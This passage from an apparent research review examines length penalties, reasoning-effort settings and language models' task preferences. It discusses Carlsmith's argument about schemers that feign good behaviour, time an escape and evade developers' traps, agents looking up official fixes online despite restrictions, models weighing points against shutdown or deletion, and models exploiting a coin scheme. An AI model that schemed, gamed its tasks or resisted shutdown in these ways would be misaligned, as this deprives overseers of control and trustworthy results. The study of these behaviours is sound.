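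The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes many attempts to shorten reasoning without losing accuracy, often by relaxing the length penalty where longer reasoning might be needed. In *Thinking Fast and Right*, Su and Cardie (2025) raised the penalty when the model was getting most answers right and lowered it when accuracy dropped. They report much shorter reasoning with accuracy largely intact. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found, however, that accuracy collapsed once answers became shorter than the model needed.

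*StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured the trade-off between reasoning length and score in a model with 4 billion parameters that wrote about 2,100 tokens per problem and scored 60.4% on a test of decisions. Training with a penalty on reasoning beyond 512 tokens roughly halved the length and cut the score to 52.9%. Training with no length penalty gave 61.7%, but the reasoning was 40% longer, and about a third of responses hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing.

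The average obscures how the penalty's effect on accuracy varied with the number of tokens the model had previously used on a problem. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on problems where the model had used fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those where it had used between 2,048 and 4,095.

Other penalties barely changed the model's behaviour. *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that on competition mathematics, a model was right 16% of the time when forced to answer without reasoning, and 86% of the time at the point where further reasoning added little. The researchers then tried to train models to stop near that point by giving each problem its own shrinking budget. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 83%, but reasoning became at most 6% shorter, and one simple penalty for all problems worked better than any of the individual budgets. Training removed the longest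 rambling attempts but didn't make the model stop sooner on a typical attempt. According to the paper, this is because a single score for 5,000 tokens gives little information about which of them the model could have left out.

Models can also save tokens without doing less reasoning. Thinking Machines trained Inkling, a model it released in July 2026, with a cost per token. During training, Inkling's reasoning dropped much of its grammar but remained comprehensible, and its final answers were unaffected. The company says the reward didn't target style, so the saving in tokens alone caused the change.

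### Higher effort settings spend more on easy tasks

Many models now let users choose a reasoning effort, such as low, medium or high. Developers often create these settings by putting a cost on tokens during training. *DeepSeek-V4* used a different length penalty and context window for each reasoning mode, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses an exponential token penalty. Thinking Machines trained Inkling with a cost per token that varied with the effort level stated in its instructions, so the model could learn to adjust its token use to the stated level.

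Sun and colleagues compared the settings of eight models on mathematics, science questions, work in a computer terminal and software repairs. To separate spending from success, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting, where the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on software repairs, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because each task took 28.4 calls to the model instead of 14.7, and each call had to process the growing history.

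Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls and cost more than four times as much as on the low setting, where it averaged 5.4. An agent that thinks less at each step may need more steps, so the number of tokens in its written reasoning is a poor measure of its total effort.

Higher settings also came with more checking. Claude Sonnet 5 planned or completed an average of 6.6 checks at its lowest annotated setting and 12.3 at its highest on the terminal tasks it solved at both. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. Longer runs contain more checks, but evaluation also changed more as a share of behaviour than any of the other nine categories. Since several of these models learned their lower settings under stronger length penalties, the penalties may have discouraged checking. The study doesn't establish this,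 because it compares finished models and some developers don't disclose how they trained their settings.

Extra checking didn't always help. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 at the high setting and 73 at the next setting up, where it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five it had failed. Each task ran only once per setting, though, and in a follow-up with four runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

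These results count against the idea that models use as little effort as possible, but they are compatible with a model that weighs trained costs sensibly, because the model doesn't know whether its first answer is right. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being correct after 1,000 tokens, and a 500-token check would raise that to 97%. With λ at 0.0001, stopping is worth 0.855 and checking 0.825. With λ at 0.00001, stopping is worth 0.941 and checking 0.955. A model that responded optimally to the weaker penalty would run the check on every such task, including the 95% where it was already right.

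However, the models weren't good at judging how much effort a task needed. When Sun and colleagues asked them to choose a setting from the task description, their choices weren't consistently better than random ones. It worked better to start at the lowest setting and move to the highest only if the first attempt failed an outside check. For GPT-5.6-sol on the terminal tasks, this raised success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut costs by 17.4% compared with always using the top setting. These gains depend on having a reliable checker and giving the model a second attempt.

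### Token counts follow human response times

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) asked whether models use more tokens on problems that take people longer. They gave two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, six sets of problems that people had also solved, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about causes. Averaged over each set, token counts and human response times correlated at about 0.89 at all three effort settings. That figure comes from only six averages, but the two measures also correlated within each set, at between 0.24 and 0.91.

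Within arithmetic, people took longer on sums with more numbers, more digits or a carried digit, and the models also used more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This makes it less likely that, as some critics had suggested, the models were just following a fixed template for answer length.

The effort setting had little effect on token use. On arithmetic, the models used almost exactly as many tokens at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting caps token use, and that training has already fixed how many tokens a model uses on each kind of problem. If so, a model's token use reflects the costs that applied during its training, and removing those costs afterwards wouldn't change it much.

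The evidence for the ceiling covers one family of models on fairly short problems. Sun and colleagues found much larger effects of the setting in eight other models, whose developers trained the settings in various ways. The evidence is also limited for Hu and Wang's central result, that the match with human response times is the same at every setting. As they point out, an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the token counts. Their statistical tests favored no effect but were inconclusive.

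The match between token counts and response times does not show that models try to save effort. A sum with three numbers takes more steps to write out than a sum with two, so even a model with no penalty on length would use more tokens for it. Token counts are a reasonable rough measure of how much work a problem takes, but not of how strongly a model avoids work.

### Could pressure for short reasoning affect which goals a model learns?

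A length penalty might also influence which goals emerge from training. Suppose two goals lead to the same good answers, but a model with the second goal must first work out why good answers would serve that goal. If the penalty applies to reasoning, training should favour the first goal. The cost here is the thinking needed to pursue a goal, and it could matter even if both goals require identical actions.

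The speed argument in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) concerns the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as a way to gain power later. It has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and check whether the time has come to act against its developers. If it also tries to undermine them in the meantime, it has to plan how to do so without getting caught. A model whose goal is simply to do the task well needs none of this reasoning.

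On the other hand, training may favour simplicity, and schemers can have simpler goals because many different goals would motivate scheming. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith supposes that a network can perform 10,000 sequential steps of computation per input and that deciding to play along with training takes ten. Scheming then uses 0.1% of the computation that could have gone towards earning reward. He estimates that a more complicated goal would take up at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the network's parameters, so he expects the extra computation to matter more than the simpler goal.

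He also gives the main reply, that both differences could easily be too small to affect the outcome of training. Training may not optimise hard enough for a saving of 0.1% to matter, and choices such as when to stop training could matter far more. The saving could be smaller still if a model does the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or stores the conclusion and reuses it. A model can't as easily reuse a conclusion about when it is safe to escape, because it has to keep checking and its developers may set traps. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase the cost of scheming by putting models under time pressure and making them plan in readable text, but this might also make them less capable.

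A length penalty applies only to written tokens. In 5,000 tokens of reasoning, 0.1% is 5 tokens, which would lower the reward by 0.0005 with λ at 0.0001. If a model is right 80% of the time, the reward for a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.4, and averaging over about 640,000 attempts reduces that to 0.0005. Thinking Machines used over 30 million attempts to train Inkling, so a saving this small could be detectable in principle. But the results in *The Halt Vector* suggest that training is poor at finding which tokens to cut, even when it could save far more than five. A length penalty also doesn't affect extra reasoning that the model does inside the network without writing it down.

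Some of Sun and colleagues' results come closer to testing whether low effort discourages side strategies. In the original software repair tasks, the history of the code sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest setting. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% and 68.2% of tasks. Low effort made this behaviour rarer, even though looking up an answer might seem to save effort. The speed argument would predict this for strategies that take extra reasoning. But every setting used the same model, so the difference shows how the model behaved at higher effort, and its goals may have been the same throughout.

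## Do language models prefer tasks that take less work?

Given a choice, language models tend to avoid repetitive work. They don't seem to avoid work in general, and more capable models do more of it when they are free to choose what to do. Studies have found conflicting results on whether a model tries harder at a task because it prefers the outcome.

### Short lists and long lists

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models two versions of a task, one exactly twice as long as the other. Each model wrote its choice on the first line of its reply and then did that version. Three tasks were tedious: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, writing one-sentence metaphors, and inventing joke expansions for acronyms, such as "Never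 Actually Starts Anything" for NASA.

Each model chose between a shorter and a longer list, with lengths ranging from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. Metaphors take more words each, so those lists ranged from 1 versus 2 to 16 versus 32. Each model made 900 choices, with 30 trials for each of five pairs of lengths in each of six tasks. These choices are revealed preferences because the model has to do the work it picks, although the extra tokens don't reduce any reward once training is over.

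To compare tasks of the same length, the researchers fitted a curve for each model and task:

chance of choosing the shorter list = σ(a + b × log₂T)

Here σ is the logistic function and T is the average number of tokens the model used on the shorter list, including any reasoning. The tedium gap is the average of the curve for tedious tasks minus the average of the curve for creative ones, both taken over the range of lengths the model typically produced. A model that chose the shorter list 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% for creative ones would have a tedium gap of 0.3.

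Models were usually more likely to choose the shorter list when the task was tedious, and the gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score. Its correlation with the gap was 0.83 (p = 0.01) among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that answered without reasoning, it was 0.58 (p = 0.10), which could plausibly be chance. With six other measures of capability, the first correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 and the second from 0.32 to 0.78, though some of these figures come from only six or seven models.

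In both groups, more capable models chose the short version of tedious tasks more often. The more capable reasoning models also chose the long version of creative tasks more often, so part of the gap between their choices on tedious and creative tasks comes from choosing more creative work.

Some models choose largely by position. In another of the paper's tests, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of picking the first of two equally good options were about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues put the shorter list first or second at random, so this bias can't create a tedium gap, but it can make a real one look smaller. If a model with a true gap of 0.3 picks the first option regardless of content in half of its trials, its measured gap falls to 0.15. Reasoning models had less position bias on average than the others, but within each group the bias didn't fall steadily as capability rose, so it probably doesn't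 explain the trend.

Models' behavior when they had complete freedom is evidence against a general preference for less output. When asked to write about anything they wanted, all of them wrote more on average than when answering ordinary questions. When given a terminal, web access and up to ten turns of "free time", the more capable models used their tools more (r = 0.65).

### Could the models be saving tokens?

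Wang and colleagues argue that tedium aversion can't be a way of saving tokens, because models would then avoid long creative lists just as much as long tedious ones. A little algebra shows how far this argument goes. Suppose each item is worth v to the model and takes t tokens, and each token costs c. A list of n items has a net value of n × (v − ct), and doubling the list adds the same amount again. If b measures how consistently the model takes the better option, then

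log-odds of choosing the shorter list = b × (c × T − n × v)

where T = nt is the length of the shorter list. If items are worth nothing in themselves, only T matters, and tedious and creative lists of equal length should give equal choices. The tedium gap rules that out.

The gap shows that something besides length matters, but it doesn't rule out a token cost. Suppose each token costs 0.01, a temperature conversion takes 5 tokens and is worth 0, and a metaphor takes 30 tokens and is worth 0.5. A list of 30 conversions and a list of 5 metaphors both take 150 tokens. Doubling the list of conversions lowers its net value by 1.5, while doubling the list of metaphors raises its net value by 1. With b at 1, the model chooses the shorter list 82% of the time for conversions and 27% of the time for metaphors, even though every token costs the same.

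Matching tasks on the length of the shorter list is also a problem, because a model that saves tokens should respond to the extra tokens in the longer one. A reasoning model might use 800 tokens working out what makes a good crossword clue and 200 writing a few. Doubling that list might add only another 200. If the model worked through temperature conversions one by one, a list that took 1,000 tokens would take about 2,000 when doubled. The two short lists have the same T, but doubling the conversion list adds five times as many tokens. This could inflate the gap in reasoning models, where the correlation with capability is strongest. Matching tasks on the number of extra tokens would remove the problem.

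### Errors, boredom and rewards for length

Long mechanical lists also carry more risk of failure, because a converted temperature can be wrong, while even a dull metaphor meets the request. The prompt didn't allow models to show any working, so those that couldn't reason beforehand had to convert each number without intermediate steps. If a model gets each item right with the same probability, its chance of getting the whole list right falls quickly as the list gets longer.

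| Accuracy per item | 5 items | 10 items | 80 items | 160 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 45% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 92% | 85% |

A model that had learned to maximise its chance of a perfect answer would choose the shorter list, most reliably when the lists were long. But a more accurate model gains less from this choice. Choosing 80 items over 160 raises the chance of a perfect answer by 25 percentage points for the first model in the table and by 7 for the second. The tedium gap grew with capability, which counts against this explanation unless more capable models are also much better at anticipating their mistakes or have trained more on tasks with checkable answers. A dull task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list of words, would be a better test.

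Models may also be imitating people, who get bored. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. The models gave repetitive tasks low ratings, and they explained low ratings with words such as "tedious", "repetitive" and "chore". The kind of task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings.

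The researchers then asked 162 people to rate 60 of the tasks. Some judged how motivated a typical person would be to do them, and others how motivated an AI system would be. The models' own ratings correlated with both sets of judgements, at 0.47 for people and 0.39 for AI, although the two sets were unrelated to each other. Models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which participants expected of humans but not of AI. A model can't volunteer at a shelter, so imitation is by far the easiest explanation for that answer, and it could equally explain a dislike of alphabetical sorting.

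Wang and colleagues object that developers train models to act as helpful assistants, which conflicts with avoiding tedious work. But an assistant trained on human writing could be helpful and still treat sorting words as dull. More capable models avoid tedious work more, but this doesn't rule out imitation of human writing, because a more capable model is probably a better imitator.

Testing base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained as assistants, would help show where the gap comes from. If they showed it too, it would most likely come from human writing; otherwise, later training would be responsible. Wang and colleagues had no base models to test, which they list as a limitation, but they still call many of the preferences "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't explain them. That seems premature, because training objectives could explain the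 tedium gap completely. If training rewarded longer answers in open-ended writing but only correctness in mechanical tasks, a model would learn to write more metaphors but would gain nothing from converting more temperatures.

A later experiment, *Social Priors* (2026), tests whether a model's preferences depend on who benefits from the work. It uses 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks and describes the same task in several ways: a user needs the result, a third party will use it, the model does it for its own interest, or nobody will read it. It presents every pair in both orders to control for position bias and lets the model opt out. A model that saves tokens should treat a task the same way whatever the description, while one that imitates a bored employee might avoid tedious tasks less when somebody needs the result.

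### Disliking tedium and liking difficulty

Anthropic also tests its Claude models' task preferences and publishes the results in the system cards for new models. According to Wang and colleagues, these results cover five features of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic converted pairwise choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. *do llms have stable preferences*, a similar independent test, explains that Anthropic set the rating for opting out at 0. A positive rating therefore means the model would rather do the task than opt out.

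Anthropic found that models' preference for a task rose with its judged difficulty, and that this trend was strongest, at the time, in Claude Mythos Preview. Harder tasks usually take more tokens, but preferring them is compatible with an aversion to tedium if difficulty and repetition affect preference separately. In a toy model, a task's appeal might be 3 × difficulty − 2 × repetition, with both measured from 0 to 1.

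| Task | Difficulty | Repetition | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert 5 temperatures | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Convert 160 temperatures | 0.1 | 1 | −1.7 |
| Prove a new theorem | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Check 160 proofs of the same theorem | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 |

This model prefers the theorem to either list of conversions, and the short list to the long one. Wang and colleagues varied how much repetition a task involved while keeping the difficulty of each item constant. Anthropic's analysis compares tasks of different difficulty, and the harder ones aren't necessarily more repetitive. An experiment that varied repetition and difficulty independently, as in the table, could measure the effect of each.

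A preference for harder tasks would also put an upper limit on a model's aversion to using tokens. Suppose the proof takes 5,000 tokens and the 160 conversions take 1,000. The proof leads by 4.2 points, so this aversion would reverse the choice only if it exceeded 1.05 points per 1,000 tokens. The choice would not reveal a smaller aversion.

It's less clear that difficulty itself attracts the models. Difficult tasks may also be more interesting, more useful or better written, and Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written questions and those where a good answer could help a lot. A model could also acquire something like learned industriousness if harder tasks earned more reward in training, though methods such as GRPO, which compare answers to the same prompt, wouldn't teach this directly. Training a model to play a curious assistant could make it like hard problems even if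 they earned no more reward than easy ones.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Choosing a task is one sign of a preference. Another is putting in more effort when something desirable depends on the result. An agent that weighs effort against outcomes would choose the effort e that maximises

worth of the outcome × chance of success with effort e − cost of e

so a more valuable outcome would justify more effort.

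Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and used these choices to fit a score for every outcome. The scores correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so each model had a fairly consistent ranking.

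The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each piece as a competition entry and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each item, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language-model judges compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers used the same judging procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

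| Prompt under test | Compared with | Share of comparisons won, without ties | Clear improvements, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Call for maximum effort | No such call | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | – |

The 28 cases are the combinations of seven models and four tasks. For preferred outcomes, each case has at most 300 comparisons. Because Zhou and Ackerman corrected for running 28 tests, a model would have needed to win about 59% of its comparisons to show a clear improvement. The zero in the table is therefore only weak evidence against small effects. The overall average is more informative, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. If preferred outcomes improve the writing at all, the effect is much smaller than that of calling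 the model "world-class".

Word counts show the same pattern. Asking for effort lengthened essays by about 17 words and incident reports by 66, while a preferred outcome added 0.3 and 1.6. Neither a larger difference between the two outcomes nor letting the models reason before writing strengthened the effect of the preferred outcome. The researchers tested reasoning only on essays.

The call for effort improved the models' writing, so they weren't already doing their best. Yet preferred outcomes didn't improve it over the ordinary prompt from the effort experiment. This would be hard to explain even if effort were no burden to a model. A better outcome then couldn't improve the writing further, but only because any outcome the model valued at all would already justify its best work. Either the models didn't value these outcomes much as incentives, or they weren't weighing effort against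 outcomes when they wrote. The call for effort may have worked simply as an instruction about the kind of text the user wanted.

The models wrote worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the models probably didn't ignore what the sponsor promised to fund. This doesn't show that they adjust their effort to the value of an outcome, because developers train models not to help with harmful projects, and poor work may be a weak form of refusal.

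*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined donation advice, refusals and task performance in five models. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, advice and refusals followed the models' preferences, but the effects on performance were mixed or absent. This agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's own experiment, since giving advice and refusing are both choices and neither requires the model to try harder.

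*Value Leakage* (2026) is harder to reconcile with it. The paper reports that in an agentic task that leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the money. Persistence is a kind of effort, so here a model's values do seem to affect how much work it does. The results may differ because an agent that works in steps has to decide repeatedly whether to continue, and each of those decisions resembles the choices that preferences predict well. Writing an essay doesn't force a similar decision. The models might also stop early when they object to the recipient without working any longer for recipients they like, which would match the effect of harmful outcomes. Comparing liked recipients with neutral ones would test this.

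### Offers of money and calls to give up

Preferences between tasks show a similar pattern, though the comparison is messier. In Nahum and colleagues' study, models tended to choose tasks that they had rated as more motivating in a separate session. When a model chose the same task from a pair both times, its motivation rating for that task was on average 12 points higher than for the other. The researchers told the model to carry out the task it chose, but stopped it once it had chosen.

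Models also did better on tasks they had rated as more motivating. Motivation correlated with answer quality, as judged by another language model, at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on how the researchers asked about motivation, and with answer length at 0.18 to 0.30. But the tasks also differed in other ways. One of them, counting from 1 to 1 billion, is both dull and impossible to finish. Overall motivation also correlated at 0.80 with a factor that combined the model's sense of mastery with its lack of fear about the task. A model that expects to do badly may report low motivation and then do badly, without the low motivation causing the poor performance.

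Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the description of a task. Offering $1,000 for success made models report more motivation and choose the task more often, but its effects on the quality and length of their answers varied by model. Threatening a loss of money had a stronger effect than offering a gain in every model except Llama 3.1. Telling models that a task was meaningless or futile reliably made their answers shorter and worse. However, the futility message included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to try less. Zhou and Ackerman's message called for more effort, and a model could follow either message without caring about the outcome.

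*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested whether offering language models money made them more accurate on the kind of tasks that economists use to measure effort in people. Some prompts also told the model to act as a human. Mentioning payment was associated with slightly more success, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper concludes that language models have "no effort margin to adjust", because the model's architecture fixes the computation for a query regardless of any promised payment.

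This explanation fails however one interprets the null result, because a model can adjust its effort in response to a prompt. The computation for each token is roughly fixed, but the number of tokens can vary. Zhou and Ackerman's call for effort produced longer and better writing, and the threat of losing money produced longer answers in Nahum and colleagues' experiment. A better explanation is that a promise of money gives the model no reason to change its effort, since it never gets the money and may have had no training in which such promises affected its reward.

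The results on money conflict less than they seem to. Offers of money change a model's choice of task more reliably than its performance. Accuracy tests may miss small changes in effort, because on many questions a model either knows the answer or doesn't. Nahum and colleagues' judge, by contrast, also gave credit for creativity and attention to detail. But their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the effects varied so much among just five of them that the results may not hold for newer models.

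### Trading points against penalties

Researchers can also test what a model would give up to avoid a penalty. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a one-turn game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to maximise their points but attached a penalty to choosing 3, with a severity from 0 to 10. Five versions of the game each used a different penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. A sixth version replaced the penalty with a reward of free time for choosing 2.

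The researchers ran each prompt 50 times at each of the 11 levels and fitted a logistic curve to the choices. The indifference point is the severity at which the curve crosses 50%. For deletion, severity was the chance that somebody would delete the model's weights. Claude Opus 4.1 chose 3 only when that chance was zero, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a chance of up to 40% and refused at 50%.

Choosing 3 over 2 gains one point. Taken literally, accepting a 40% chance of deletion but refusing a 50% chance implies that a model considers deletion as bad as losing between 2 and 2.5 points. Opus 4.1 refused even a 10% chance, which implies that it considers deletion worse than losing 10 points. It's hard to believe that either model values its survival at a stable number of points in a made-up game. No version of the game varied the number of points at stake, which would have shown whether these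 valuations stayed the same.

Twenty-three of the 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward showed a statistically significant response to severity. Mikaelson and colleagues classified only five of the 48 as coherent trade-offs, 17 as weak, and 26 as showing no trade-off.

The count of five is probably too low, because a model's choices qualified as coherent only if they moved in one direction at every step up in severity. With 50 runs per level, chance can easily break this pattern. If a model's true rates of choosing 3 at two neighbouring levels were 55% and 50%, the measured rates would come out in the wrong order about 30% of the time. GPT-4o's choices varied by 90 percentage points as the restrictions on its capabilities increased, but still fell into the weak category.

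The 26 without a trade-off are ambiguous too, because a model that always chooses 3 may have no aversion to the penalty or may be following the instruction to maximise points. Preferences were more consistent in other tests. In the questions that Wang and colleagues used, more capable models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. They also cite *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which found moderate internal coherence in models' revealed preferences.

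Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models avoided penalties only because a shutdown or lost capabilities would stop them from earning points in later rounds. They repeated the game but told the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior hardly changed, which suggests that it wasn't avoiding penalties to protect future points. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial evidence that it had been protecting future points.

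That inference is weak, because the final-round test used only 10 runs per level, and the smaller sample is enough to explain the loss of significance. GPT-5's coefficient changed from −0.20 to −0.16. With a fifth of the data, a coefficient of −0.16 would have a p-value of about 0.13 even if nothing else had changed, close to the reported 0.15.

None of the penalties took effect, so these are stated preferences, not revealed ones. Tagliabue and Dung built virtual rooms that did charge models coins from a budget, but some models found a way to exploit the payment scheme. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so without hesitation, while Claude Opus 4 wrote about feeling torn and in one run stopped itself from visiting any more rooms. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that models may simply have chosen actions that yielded more coins, without weighing coins against the content they liked, but they think the differences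 among models make this less likely.

### What these choices reveal about past costs

The tedium experiment comes closest to this report's question, but it offers a choice between more and less of the same task, so it doesn't measure how much a model favours tedious and creative tasks when both take the same amount of work. A direct comparison would offer, say, 200 tokens of temperature conversions or 200 tokens of metaphors, with an equal chance of success at each. If models preferred the metaphors, that would be evidence that they place a higher standing value on creative work.

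Avoiding conversions still wouldn't be evidence that past cost had made models value them less. A model could avoid conversions because length penalties in training had made them unrewarding, because it imitates people who find them dull, or because its developers rewarded lively writing. All three would produce the same choices in a finished model. Length penalties are perhaps the least likely explanation where developers use group comparisons, which don't put long tasks at a disadvantage.

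The experiments with promised outcomes are less relevant to this question. Zhou and Ackerman's models had presumably never had to work to save lives in any country, so past effort could not have lowered the value they placed on those outcomes. The results help show whether a model works harder for outcomes it values more. If the quality of its work barely changes when the promised outcome is one it prefers, mediocre work on a task is poor evidence that the model places a low value on what the task achieves.

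In the penalty games, the prompt that asks the model to choose also states the penalty. A model that takes 2 points to avoid a shutdown is responding to that stated penalty, and it would make the same choice whether or not earlier costs had any lasting effect on it. None of these studies varied a task's action cost during training, so none can show that this cost caused a preference.
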